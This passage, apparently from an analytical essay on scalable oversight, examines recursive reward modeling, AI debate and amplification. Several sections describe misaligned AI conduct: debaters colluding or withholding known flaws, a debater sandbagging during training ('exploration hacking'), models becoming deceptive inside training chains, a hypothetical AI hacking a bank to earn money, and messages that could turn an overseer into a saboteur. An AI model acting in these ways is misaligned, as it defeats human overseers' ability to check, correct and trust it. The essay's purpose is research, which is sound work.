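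At the lowest level, $A_1$ checks statements about a single chapter. It receives a statement such as "Ilva never forgives her brother" and looks for the passage that counts most strongly against it. The human is given the statement, the 15-page chapter, and two passages that $A_1$ picked on different attempts. The human reads the chapter and decides which passage counts more strongly against the statement.

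One level up, $A_2$ writes reports on whole novels. The human has a four-page report on a 600-page novel they haven't read. $A_1$ has searched all 40 chapters for evidence against the report's main claims. The report says that Ilva never forgives her brother, but $A_1$ has found a page in chapter 31 where she gives him their father's sword and asks him to come home. The human reads that page, decides that she has forgiven him, and marks the report down.

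At the top level, $A_3$ writes the novels. The human has a new novel and $A_2$'s report on it. According to the report, the plot is easy to follow and the prose is good, but the villain changes sides near the end for no reason. The human may check that part of the novel, and then decides how good the novel is.

Protocol depth is two, because two trained assistants stand between the question about the novel and the unaided judgement of a chapter. Cognitive depth is also about two, since the human has to think about a piece of work and the help they get in judging it. But with ten agents in the series, cognitive depth would stay the same, because the human would judge the work of $A_{10}$ with help from $A_9$ and wouldn't have to think about the other eight.

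In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, the proposal's lead author, defines the levels by what the human can judge. A task is on level one if people can evaluate it reliably by themselves, on level two if they can do so with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. For example, people often miss bugs in a large program, but they can usually confirm a bug once an assistant has pointed to the line and the input that triggers it. Writing the program is then a level-two task. But if proving that the bug exists takes a complicated test, the human may need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test. So a task's level depends partly on how hard it is to demonstrate flaws in the work, which the human may not know in advance.

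### Two linked judgements

Each time an assistant helps, the human judges two things. Suppose $A_2$ proposes a plan, $x$, for moving the hospital's records over a weekend. $A_1$ then names the eighty hours needed to copy the records as the plan's largest weakness, $y$. The human decides whether this is a real weakness, which provides feedback for training $A_1$, and whether the plan is good enough in light of it, which provides feedback for training $A_2$.

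The human needs to get the first decision right to make the second one well. If the eighty hours include an archive that can wait, the objection fails and the plan may be fine. A human who accepts the objection anyway rewards $A_1$ for a bad objection and may penalise $A_2$ for a good plan.

Leike and colleagues express the arrangement as a formula:

$$\exists x\,\forall y\;\varphi(x,y)$$

Here $\varphi(x,y)$ means that the human passes plan $x$ after considering weakness $y$. The formula means that there is a plan the human would pass whatever weakness $A_1$ named. If the verdict is either pass or fail, $A_2$ wins when the plan passes and $A_1$ wins when it fails, which makes the exchange a very short debate. Each further agent adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula, as each further statement does in Irving and colleagues' comparison of debate with complexity theory.

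The formula makes the procedure look better than it is, because "for every $y$" covers all possible weaknesses and the human hears about only one. Suppose $A_1$ points out that the plan has the wrong telephone number for the technicians but misses the fact that nobody has tested the backup. The human correctly decides that the number is wrong and that this hardly matters, and approves a bad plan. Leike makes the same point about software in his talk, where he says that the human can verify a bug the assistant reports, but the assistant may not have found them all. The human can confirm that a weakness is real, but would have to know about the others to confirm that it is the largest.

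### How the human's task differs from a debate judge's

In the prime debate, the judge decides that 75 is not a prime number, and the rules determine the result from that decision. A human who evaluates a novel has no such rule. $A_2$ reports on the plot, the characters, the prose and the spelling, and Leike and colleagues leave the human to decide how to combine these reports into one verdict.

Judging the report can be hard even when nothing is nested. If good prose always adds a point and a dull plot always takes one away, the human can deal with each part of the report separately. But a dull plot may matter less in a novel with strong characters, unless the prose is flat as well. Halford and colleagues found that people begin to fail when about four factors interact like this. The recursion limits how many levels the human has to think about at once, but not how many factors they have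 to weigh at the same level.

The two methods also go through the levels in different orders. A debate moves down the claim tree in a single session, and the human judges at the bottom. Recursive reward modeling starts at the bottom and works up over successive rounds of training. By the time the human reads $A_2$'s report on a novel, the single chapters have already been checked, and the human needn't think about that work, just as a nurse can read a thermometer without thinking about how it was calibrated. Leike and colleagues suggest that training all the agents together may work better in practice, so that each one is trained on the kind of work it will be given. The human would then switch between levels from one session to the next, but each session would still involve one outcome and one layer of help.

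A debater always has an opponent who gains by exposing a mistake, but an assistant in recursive reward modeling may not. The assistant that looks for weaknesses in a plan gains when the plan fails, but the assistant that summarises a novel gains by writing summaries the human approves of. Leike and colleagues allow agents to play against each other but don't require it. Without an opponent to point out what $A_2$'s report omits, the human has to hope that training taught $A_2$ to report any serious fault in the novel.

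### The argument by induction

Leike and colleagues defend the series of agents by comparing it to mathematical induction. A proof by induction shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that if it is true of any positive whole number, it is also true of the next. The statement is therefore true of every positive whole number. Similarly, they argue that $A_1$ does what the human wants because the human could judge its work unaided. On their argument, if $A_{k-1}$ does what the human wants, the human can rely on its help to judge the work of $A_k$, and so can train $A_k$ to do what the human wants too.

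This is a good argument against the worry about nesting because it assumes only that a person can judge one outcome with reliable help, whatever number of levels they can follow. But each step in mathematics preserves truth, while each agent is only approximately right. Leike and colleagues therefore make the argument conditional on a limit to how far errors accumulate, and they leave open whether there is one.

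Evan Hubinger is less convinced that the result can be trusted. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he unrolls the series into a tree in which a human consults a model, which learned from a human who consulted another model, and so on. He calls it "a very open question" whether this tree would do what people want. One could at least try to work out how a tree of humans consulting each other would behave, but every second member of this tree is a model with its own training process, which might have made it deceptive. Anyone who wants to predict what the whole series will do therefore still has to deal with the nesting, even though the human never has to think about it.

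The argument also requires the human's evaluation to cover everything that matters. Leike and colleagues say the human must divide up the evaluation exhaustively, because the new agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. Suppose the human asks for reports on a novel's plot, characters, prose and spelling but forgets about originality. An agent trained on this evaluation may find that the easiest way to score well on all four is to copy an old novel and change the names. Such an omission might do no harm in an ordinary review, since most novelists wouldn't take advantage of it, but an agent in training tries many things and repeats whatever scores well.

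Leike and colleagues hope to solve this problem with more recursion. One agent would propose how to divide up the evaluation, and another would point out what the proposal leaves out. The human could then easily see that originality belongs on the list. This would probably catch many omissions, but it has the same weakness as the search for a plan's largest flaw. The human can recognise a missing item when an assistant names it but can't tell whether anything else is missing. Leike and colleagues also suggest using later real-world results as feedback. For the novel, these might include whether readers finish it or whether another author sues.

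The human does less of the work as the series gets longer. A person judging $A_1$ reads all 15 pages of a chapter, while a person judging $A_3$ may read five or ten pages in connection with a 600-page novel. Leike and colleagues expect the human's contribution to become more abstract or coarser as $k$ grows, with automated systems filling in the details once the human trusts them to. In his 2023 talk, Leike says the eventual aim is for machines to do all the intellectual labour of evaluation, so that people can concentrate on expressing their preferences. This division of labour is attractive, but a person who has read only ten pages can express a preference only about the novel as the assistant describes it.

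### Summarising books

The best-known attempt to use this kind of recursion on a real task is *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which trained versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. Labellers, who were paid to supply training feedback, took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. Collecting feedback on whole books would have taken over 50 times as long per item as the recursive method.

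A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of a few hundred words. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until it had one summary of the whole book, usually three levels above the passages. It also received summaries of the earlier text as context. Labellers wrote some summaries for the model to imitate. They also compared pairs of the model's summaries, and Wu and colleagues used these comparisons to train a reward model.

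At the lowest level, a labeller read a passage from the book and chose between two summaries of it. Reading took about two and a half minutes, and choosing took another minute and a half. One level up, the labeller chose between two attempts to condense 10 to 13 short summaries that had been joined together. The labeller looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points and, mainly at the higher levels, for larger themes rather than lists of events. At every level, the labeller judged the new summary only against the text directly beneath it. Above the lowest level, that text consisted of other summaries rather than the book.

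Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, after its training data had been collected. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Labellers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 and just over 15% a 5, scores they also gave to some human summaries. On average, however, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. They often read like lists of events and mixed up the characters, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he had been president.

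Summaries of whole books also received much lower ratings than the individual steps had. Wu and colleagues explain that mistakes from every level end up in the final summary. In one of their examples, from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. He wants to dance, but the passage doesn't make this clear, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level, who saw only the summary, would have had no reason to object to the proposal and might have marked down a summary that left it out. The labeller would have judged that step correctly and still passed the error up a level.

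Feedback from the upper levels didn't clearly help, either. A model trained only on the first group of passages in each book, and on the step that combined them, did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. A later model with more training on all levels did noticeably worse. Wu and colleagues couldn't explain this and didn't rule out a bug. One possible cause is that labellers had poor summaries to work from, since they agreed with each other less often when those summaries were less coherent.

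These results are weaker evidence about recursive reward modeling than they may seem, because the study left out part of the human's task. Wu and colleagues say that their approach counts as a form of recursive reward modeling if the purpose of the lower summaries is to help the human evaluate the higher ones. In the full method, the human would judge whether a summary was true to the book, treating the lower summaries as help that might be wrong, but their labellers had to assume the lower summaries were accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book when something looked contradictory, which they thought might have reduced the build-up of errors. But GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time (roughly 1,500 words), and the change would have complicated both the software and the labellers' work.

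The study does show that people can give useful feedback on a task far too long for them to judge directly. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's post *Summarizing books with human feedback* thought the main point for AI safety was that the human feedback needed hardly grows with the length of the book. The commenter also expected the summaries to be worse than those of a model trained on the whole task at once. Language models can now read an entire novel at once, so there is much less reason to summarise one in 200 pieces.

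*Summarizing books*, OpenAI's announcement of the project, called it the first large-scale experiment on scaling alignment techniques. OpenAI later said in *Our approach to alignment research* that its main direction was based on recursive reward modeling, and gave the book summaries as an example. Models that write critiques of summaries also produced an encouraging result. According to *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, the critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found alone, even though the task wasn't hard for humans and the model wasn't better at it than they were. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared ten forms of AI assistance for people who rate AI output, concentrating on the cases where an AI rater was least confident.

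Both of these later studies test a single layer of help. One layer may still be very useful. In his 2023 talk, Leike agreed with an audience member that level two would get people very far. He also guessed that human institutions already work at a mixture of levels and evaluate worse at higher ones. He gave economic policy as an example of something people may have no good way to judge.

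## How much context a single step carries with it

The case for one-step judging assumes that a person can judge a step without thinking about the levels above and below it. This was easy in the prime debate, because nothing Alice or Bob had said earlier could affect whether 75 is prime. Most claims depend more on context, and a person can misjudge them by taking them exactly as written.

### What a step can leave out

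A step may use words whose meaning depends on other parts of the argument. "There are two primes between 5 and 10" looks true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But if the debater has already counted 5 among the primes up to 5, then "between 5 and 10" has to exclude 5, and the claim is false because only 7 is left.

A step may also depend on what the argument has already assumed. "The technicians can restore the old system in three hours" may be true on an ordinary day, when the backup is in the next room, but it is false in a plan that sends the backup to a warehouse across the country.

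Finally, a step may be true but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. "The supplier has moved forty hospitals to this system" sounds like a good reason to believe that the hospital can switch in one weekend, but it is misleading if each of the forty took a month.

In all three cases, the judge can be right about the claim as it stands and still give the wrong verdict. A second judge wouldn't help much, because they would probably read the claim the same way.

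### Passing the context down or leaving it out

Suppose a debate about the hospital's plan goes down four levels, and the argument makes one assumption at each level on the way.

| Level | Claim | Assumption made at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital can switch systems in one weekend | It is a holiday weekend, when the supplier's helpline is closed |
| 1 | The copying will finish in time | The archive stays behind |
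| 2 | The live records take twenty hours to copy | The copying never stops |
| 3 | The copying can run through Friday night | The wards are already working on paper |
| 4 | One technician is enough on Friday night | – |

The judge has to rule on the last claim, that one technician is enough. Someone who sees only that claim will probably reject it, because on an ordinary Friday the wards ring the technicians all night. If the wards are working on paper, there will be few calls, and one technician seems enough. But the copying must never stop, so a lone technician can't go home to sleep. With the archive left behind, nobody has to change discs, so perhaps the technician can doze beside the machine with an alarm on. But if the alarm goes off at three in the morning, the helpline will be closed, and a second technician would be useful.

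If the protocol passes all of this down, the judge has four conditions to weigh. Some interact, since a closed helpline matters mainly because the copying can't stop. Halford and colleagues found that people begin to fail at about four interacting variables, so a judge who receives the whole history may face the overload that one-step judging was supposed to prevent. The problem gets worse with depth, because four conditions can interact in six pairs and ten can interact in 45.

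If the protocol leaves the context out, the question stays short, but the judge has to guess the missing assumptions. If each guess is independent and has a 90% chance of being right, the judge answers the intended question about 66% of the time when four assumptions are missing and about 35% of the time when ten are. A wrong guess doesn't always change the verdict, but a dishonest debater would look for cases where it does.

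The prime debate and the dispute over a bank account avoid this dilemma because a short description of the current position makes the history irrelevant. The technician's Friday night has no such description, because all four assumptions still matter at the deepest level.

In an experiment on arguments about a text, the research organisation Ought (2020) deliberately showed each participant only one step, without the context of the others. The participant estimated how likely a claim was to be true given the subclaims or quotations offered for it. The claim trees were at most two levels deep, so few assumptions could build up from one level to the next.

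### Three repairs to debate

Barnes and colleagues ran into both sides of the dilemma when they had people debate physics puzzles. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano list the problems they had found by the end of 2020 and the rule they added for each.

Structured rounds were meant to prevent evasion by narrowing the dispute to one objection at a time. The rules also keep each round short. A debater makes an argument of two to four claims, and the claims and the position they support can total at most 250 characters (about 40 words). Objections get another 250 characters, and the opponent concedes or challenges each objection.

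With this format, the judge no longer has to remember who avoided which question, because a debater who challenges an objection may have to defend that point in the next round. But the judge still has to know what the claims mean, which may require looking back at earlier rounds. Barnes and colleagues found that ambiguity became a particular problem after they introduced the format. A debater can't define much in 250 characters, and a small piece of an argument loses the surrounding text that made its meaning clear. The rules let debaters save space by numbering a phrase and using the number later, which keeps the wording the same, but the judge still can't be sure that the phrase means the same thing each time.

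The support question deals with claims that are true but misleading. Suppose a debater defends the weekend plan by saying that the supplier has moved forty hospitals, the network is new and the technicians are experienced. If all three claims are true, the honest debater loses the next round no matter which claim it is about. Barnes and Christiano therefore add the support question to every round: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can choose that question and argue that none of the three facts shows that a weekend is long enough.

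To answer it, the judge still has to consider a claim together with everything offered in its support. But that is only one level of context, usually a handful of short claims, and the judge can ignore the evidence for each of them. This is probably the most useful of the three repairs for keeping cognitive depth low. The honest debater still has to notice that relevance is the weak point and say so convincingly. Barnes and colleagues observed that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made individually true claims within that framework. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they presented one of their own, so the rules have both debaters present an argument at the same time.

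Shifting meanings were harder to fix. One puzzle was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "Its displacement" could mean the displacement of the ice alone or of the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase in the combined displacement would make it spill, but the combined displacement doesn't increase. The dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the point under challenge. The honest debater could try to explain the switch, but this meant asking the judge to compare the phrase's role in two parts of the argument, and it didn't work reliably.

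Cross-examination forces the debater to settle on a meaning. The system saves a copy of each debater at the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't pick the meaning that avoids the attack. The honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling if the copy answers "only the ice", and the claim that displacement increases if it answers "the ice and the air". The opponent can ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If the answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge that they conflict.

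Here the debaters manage the context. The questioning happens outside the main debate and takes none of the judge's time, and the judge sees only the short exchanges that a debater quotes. In the complexity-theory version of debate, this extends what a polynomial-time judge can settle from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, if the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge can now settle arguments that pass through states too long to write out for the judge, because the honest debater can hold an opponent to the details of such a state even though the judge never reads all of it.

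Barnes and colleagues are hopeful about cross-examination but don't claim it always works. The honest debater must be able to predict the opponent's answers, which is plausible if the two are copies of one model. A very evasive debater might still avoid saying anything specific enough for the honest debater to use. Barnes and colleagues also think the game may have no equilibrium, because it rewards debaters for being unpredictable to one copy of themselves while coordinating with others.

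Nobody can save a copy of a person, so trials with human debaters need substitutes for one. One is to return to the earlier round whenever an answer surprises the opponent. Another is to bring in a teammate who has seen only the earlier rounds and has to answer from the debater's notes.

When debaters disagreed about the wording of the original puzzle, they could consult a "question-definer", who knew about as much physics as the judge and saw neither the debate nor the correct answer. This gave both sides a source of context that neither controlled, but the question-definer could settle only what the original question meant, not the four assumptions behind the technician's night, which come from the argument itself. A debater can ask about those assumptions in cross-examination. A rule for probabilistically dependent answers also makes later answers take earlier ones as given, but that rule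 passes the context down again.

### How much an overseer may see at once

By 2018, researchers had already discussed how little a human overseer could see and still be useful in amplification, a proposal closely related to debate. In amplification, the overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones and passing these to assistants, who may split them again. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Saunders, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day per task and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer can read only inputs from a fixed, finite set and has to pass everything else on unread.

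The limit is this strict for security reasons. Christiano, in *Universality and security amplification*, worries that some message, perhaps a clever argument, could turn a cooperative overseer into a saboteur. Asking ten copies of the same person wouldn't help, because the argument would persuade all ten. But if the overseer sees only very short messages, testers can search for dangerous ones in advance. Christiano would feel fairly safe with $10^8$ possible messages and unsafe with $10^{30}$. According to Saunders, that range corresponds to about 10 to 38 words of ordinary English. One side's argument in a single round of Barnes and colleagues' debates would be at the top of that range.

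Christiano also tries to show that splitting a question really does produce simpler ones, and his calculation puts a number on the context that has to go. He measures the complexity of a question $Q$ as

$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q),$$

where $\mu(Q)$ is the probability that he would come up with $Q$ if someone asked him for a question at random. He supposes that half the time he would do this by thinking of a bigger question, splitting it into $N$ pieces and choosing one. If a piece $Q'$ could have come from any of the bigger questions $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$, then

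$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i).$$

The piece is therefore certain to be simpler than the question it came from if that question makes up no more than $1/(2N)$ of the sum. With 16 pieces, someone who sees only the piece should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question, so the piece must omit about five bits of information about that question. For example, "When did this happen?" could help answer whether an event caused the Great Depression, whether it resulted from the Spanish flu, or many other questions. Christiano doesn't think he has found the right definition of complexity, and he notes that a piece can be simpler for other reasons. Still, on this account, losing context is part of what makes a piece easier to handle safely.

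Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, objects that people have knowledge they can use only when they see a task as a whole. A translator may translate a sentence well without being able to explain how, and can't apply the same skill to a fragment. Christiano accepts this. Under his proposal, no translator would see the whole sentence, so the translation would be worse. If the task were split finely enough, the system might have no knowledge of French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He thinks this may be acceptable if the system learns to use outside help well.

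Wei Dai expects the same loss to affect the overseer's understanding of what people want. Someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, and an overseer who sees only small pieces would therefore take them too literally without realising it. This is more serious than a gap the judge notices, such as not knowing whether the wards will be ringing on Friday night, because a judge who sees nothing unclear has no reason to ask.

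In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai gave the example of an AI system that is asked to make money and hacks into a bank because it doesn't know the user would object. Christiano replied that a competent system would probably avoid that mistake, and he hoped the ability to detect ambiguity would improve as amplification continued. Saunders suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to train overseers to spot ambiguities. Wei Dai answered that overseers who followed such training on tiny inputs would be little more than "human transistors" carrying out somebody else's algorithm. Similarly, Saunders wrote in his own essay that if the set of inputs is finite, one could record the human's response to each and replace the human with a table.

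Christiano called Wei Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection. It seems decisive against the idea that smaller steps are always better for the human. Judging a very small step takes little attention, but it also uses little of what the person knows. A high-bandwidth overseer can use more of that knowledge but has more to absorb and is more exposed to manipulation.

Recursive reward modeling is closer to the high-bandwidth version, since the human can examine a whole plan or read a long report. Debate can be high-bandwidth or low-bandwidth, depending on whether the judge reads the transcript or only the final claim.

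### Disputing the context one piece at a time

A defender of debate can reply that the judge needs only the context that would change the verdict, and that one of the debaters has a reason to supply it. Suppose one technician isn't enough. The dishonest debater says that the wards will be working on paper, so there will be few calls. The honest debater adds that the helpline will be closed. If the dishonest debater denies this, the assumption about the helpline becomes the next claim to be debated, and the judge can look up the opening hours without thinking about the copying. If neither debater thinks the archive would make a difference, the judge never has to hear about it.

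Irving and colleagues propose something similar for questions that come with too much material to show anyone, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky or the whole internet. The debaters reveal small parts as they need them. This also partly answers Wei Dai. People can't fully explain how they recognise a cat, and that skill might be lost when nobody judges the whole picture. In a passage that Saunders quotes, Christiano describes playing three rounds of a game much like the debate over the photograph of a cat or a dog, and he thought the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are thin evidence, but they suggest that a judge can sometimes do without unspoken knowledge if the debaters can replace it with claims about details.

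Irving and colleagues point out that the method works only if debaters can't lie about the context they reveal. Two debaters can't usefully argue about how a coin landed if the judge never sees the coin. The judge can check a pixel or a helpline's published hours, but can check a debater's intended meaning only if cross-examination has put it on record. A user's unstated wishes may not be on record anywhere.

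The other limit is that some facts matter only in combination. The closed helpline is a strong objection if the copying must never stop, but a weak one if it can wait until morning. The debaters can settle each fact in a separate round, but someone still has to judge what they mean together. The judge can do this when answering the support question, which works well when two or three facts decide the matter. If eight facts decide it jointly, the judge has to consider all eight together or trust the debaters to group them sensibly.

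Recursive reward modeling doesn't guarantee an opponent who will point out missing context. The human can ask an assistant for background information, but only after realising that something is missing. A labeller who read about the mistaken marriage proposal in Wu and colleagues' study would have had no reason to ask.

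## Relying on judgements that the human does not check

Even with good context for one step, the human sees very little of the argument. A claim tree that splits in two at each of ten levels has 1,024 leaves, and a debate ends at one of them, so the judge never hears about most of the others. Similarly, someone who evaluates a novel with the help of an assistant's report relies on checks of single chapters without seeing those checks. The third premise of the case for one-step judging is that there is some reason, other than the human's own checking, to trust the parts the human doesn't read.

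### Two grounds for trust

In debate, the opponent vouches for a claim by not attacking it. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating the weekend plan, and Bob attacks Alice's claim about the copying but not her claim that the wards can work on paper. Under the rules Irving and colleagues proposed, he wins only if she loses, so he presumably thought the claim about the copying was weaker.

Bob's silence about the wards is poor evidence if he knows nothing about hospitals, or if he saw a flaw but couldn't have explained it in the time allowed. Even a capable Bob may keep quiet if the scoring gives him a reason to. In a passage that Demski quotes in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík imagines noticing a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5%, but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge. He should point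 out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but not if it means that both debaters lose.

Cooperation between the debaters would be worse, because both might know that an unchallenged claim is false. Demski thinks this worry treats the training process too much like a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Demski argues that agents learn to betray if training rewards them only for the immediate result of each move. He accepts that other kinds of training may not have this effect, and that an agent might develop aims of its own that include helping its opponent. The worry is harder to dismiss when one model plays both sides.

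A debater might also avoid certain good moves during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) call this exploration hacking in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. For example, Bob might never try a counterargument that he doesn't want humans to know about. As one test, they suggest freezing Alice and training Bob further. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, that is evidence that she hadn't been holding back. But they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

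In recursive reward modeling, the human trusts the assistant $A_2$'s report on a novel because people rewarded its good reports during training. This can fail without any bad intentions, perhaps because people rewarded reports that merely sounded thorough, or because the new novel is unlike any in $A_2$'s training. Leike and colleagues list five ways to establish trust in agents: design choices, testing, interpretability (examining an agent's inner workings), formal verification and theoretical guarantees. They also suggest that the agents in the series could share parameters or even be copies of one agent. An assistant would then probably have the same blind spots as the agent whose work it helps to evaluate.

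Debate gives the human a reason to trust a particular claim without checking it, because Bob could have attacked that claim and chose to attack something else. In recursive reward modeling, the human trusts an assistant's report because the assistant was trained to do that kind of work, and perhaps nobody had a motive to attack that particular report. If the opponent is capable, debate therefore gives the human a stronger reason for trust.

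### Whether the nesting comes back

A critic can say that this reintroduces the problem that one-step judging was meant to solve. A judge who accepts a claim because the opponent did not contest it is judging another evaluator. The judge has to believe that Bob examined the claim about the wards, that his opinion of it was sound, and that he expected the judge to accept a good objection if he raised one. This last belief is about what Bob thinks the judge would think. Bob's choice also depended on how he expected Alice to defend the claim, and her defence would have depended on what she expected from him. To understand why Bob's silence is good evidence, the judge therefore has to reason through much of the game, including rounds that nobody played.

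The same is true of the assistants. The human trusts $A_{10}$ because of $A_9$'s help, and trusts $A_9$ because of $A_8$'s help. If the human must be able to justify the final verdict, cognitive depth grows with protocol depth after all.

Barnes and colleagues make the inference explicit in their debate rules. If the debaters stop disagreeing before the depth limit, the judge is told to assume that the judge would probably have accepted any conceded objection if it had been debated, and that no other claim is open to an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted. So the judge has to draw conclusions from how they would probably have ruled in a debate that never took place.

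A defender can reply that the judge only has to follow the instruction "treat conceded objections as good", which is no more nested than "75 is not prime". The judge doesn't have to work out in each case why an uncontested claim deserves trust, because whoever designed and validated the protocol has already done so.

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, also distinguish the designer of a debate from its judge. They point out that the designer can build some rules into the software but has to leave others to the judge. Software can stop a debater from repeating a sentence, but a judge has to notice when the debater rephrases it. Software can also end a debate after a fixed number of rounds, but a judge has to decide when nobody has anything relevant left to say.

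The defender's reply is largely right. It works best when the rules settle everything above the final claim, as in the prime debate, and less well when the judge has to weigh an opponent's silence against other evidence. If Bob doesn't challenge a claim that the judge finds hard to believe, the judge has to evaluate Bob, deciding whether he knows the claim is true or has missed a flaw. A second debate about whether the first one was fair might not help. Kovařík and Carey warn that it may be even harder to judge than the original question.

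The reply also leaves all the nested reasoning to the designer. This is an improvement, because a designer can take months over it, write things down, consult colleagues and run trials. But a designer who is mistaken about what silence means may get thousands of verdicts wrong in the same way, whereas a judge who misreads a debate gets only that verdict wrong.

For debate, the designer therefore has to show that debaters attack false claims when they can, that they can usually find the flaws, and that judges recognise a flaw when someone points it out. For recursive reward modeling, the designer has to show that each assistant is reliable on the work it will actually receive, and that mistakes don't grow from one agent to the next.

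Kovařík and Carey describe a check that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A designer can run the same debate again with the speaking order reversed, and if the scores change a lot, the debate is probably a poor guide to the truth. Order can matter even in the simplified game they study, where debaters can only reveal true facts about the world, one at a time. A dishonest debater can stall by revealing a fact that sounds damaging and takes the honest debater a turn to explain away. If the debate then runs out of turns, whoever spoke last has an advantage.

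### Answers taken on faith

In his essay, Demski tries to justify debate without assuming that every correct answer has a claim tree a human could check. He assumes instead that every bad proposal has what he calls a defeater, an explanation that would convince the human that the proposal is bad. A defeater may itself be misleading, so he also assumes that every misleading defeater has a defeater of its own.

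In his example, someone has found a $100 bill, and one AI system suggests buying a kitten. A second system objects that the person may soon move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts. The second concedes. After each statement, the human decides whether it defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will defeat it in turn. These judgements are local, but the case for the kitten also depends on there being no further objection, which the human hasn't checked.

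Rohin Shah made this hidden step explicit by arranging the exchange as a claim tree. One kind of leaf in his tree contains the question "What is the best defeater to this claim?" and the answer "none". A human couldn't confirm this answer without considering every possible objection. Shah proposed that the human take such answers on faith, since they are true if both debaters play optimally. Demski asked how a human could verify that. Shah restated his proposal so that these leaves count as verified automatically. Demski replied that this amounts to giving the human an oracle for optimal play, but he granted that a human with access to a fully trained debate system has one.

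This supports the designer's side of the argument under two conditions. The judge's faith is justified if training has reached an equilibrium, where neither debater could do better by playing differently, and if honest play wins at that equilibrium. A judge can't tell from a single debate whether either condition holds.

Demski had assumed that every dishonest argument has a defeater, but he suspected that every honest argument has one too, because a misleading reply could fool the human. Shah also pointed out that if both are true, no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Any statement could be answered, so honest debaters would have no advantage. Honesty can be the only equilibrium only if at least some good arguments are unanswerable.

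Demski accepted this and argued instead that misleading replies to honest arguments may always exist but may be harder to find, so agents could settle into honest habits during training before they learn to lie well. He admitted that spelling this out had made him somewhat less confident in debate, because such a claim would be hard to be sure of.

The exchange also weakened Demski's case for an unusual scoring rule, under which a debater gains one point for a convincing objection and then loses two if the opponent defeats it. On average, an objection gains points only if it has less than a 50% chance of being defeated. Shah noted that a debater might therefore let a lie pass for fear of a misleading reply. Demski conceded that the rule's benefits depended on strange assumptions. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions didn't seem to guarantee a checkable claim tree for every question.

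An example from Demski shows that an unchallenged claim can be weak evidence. The first debater argues that 2 + 2 is 4 because it is the sum of 2 − 1 and 2 + 1. The second argues that it is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. Asked which step of the first argument is wrong, the second debater claims not to know and demands to be told which step of the rival argument is wrong. The second debater can extend that argument forever by supporting each false sum with another. Because the second debater contested the answer without contesting any of the steps, the lack of a challenge to those steps is no evidence that they are correct. Shah prefers rules that force each side to attack the other's argument.

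The other example is about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. If it was fish but no evidence of this survives, no debate will reach that answer. Shah said the honest reply is that nobody can tell, and that anyone who disagrees can try to do better. An uncontested answer is at most the best one the debaters could defend.

### Errors that build up

The argument by induction for recursive reward modeling holds only if errors don't build up without limit. If each of ten levels has an independent 2% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. With 35 levels, it is just over 50%.

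Whether the error makes the final answer wrong depends on whether the higher levels correct it. If they pass on every mistake, the answer at the top is wrong about 18% of the time. But if each level corrects half the mistakes it receives and adds its own 2%, the error rate never rises above 4%, however many levels there are. Leike and colleagues hope for something like this, and suggest using several agents together or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. Related experiments are not encouraging. The mistaken marriage proposal in Wu and colleagues' book summaries passed up to the next level, and the model that Wen and colleagues tested almost never recovered when both of the answers it was criticising were wrong.

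The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same weights, data and training may make more closely correlated mistakes than people do. In the extreme case, where all ten levels fail on exactly the same questions, the chance of any error would be only 2%, but no level would correct another, and ten favourable reports would be no stronger evidence than one. According to the forum version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, neither debate nor recursive reward modeling has a good way to combine correlated evidence.

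### Errors that a debater can aim for

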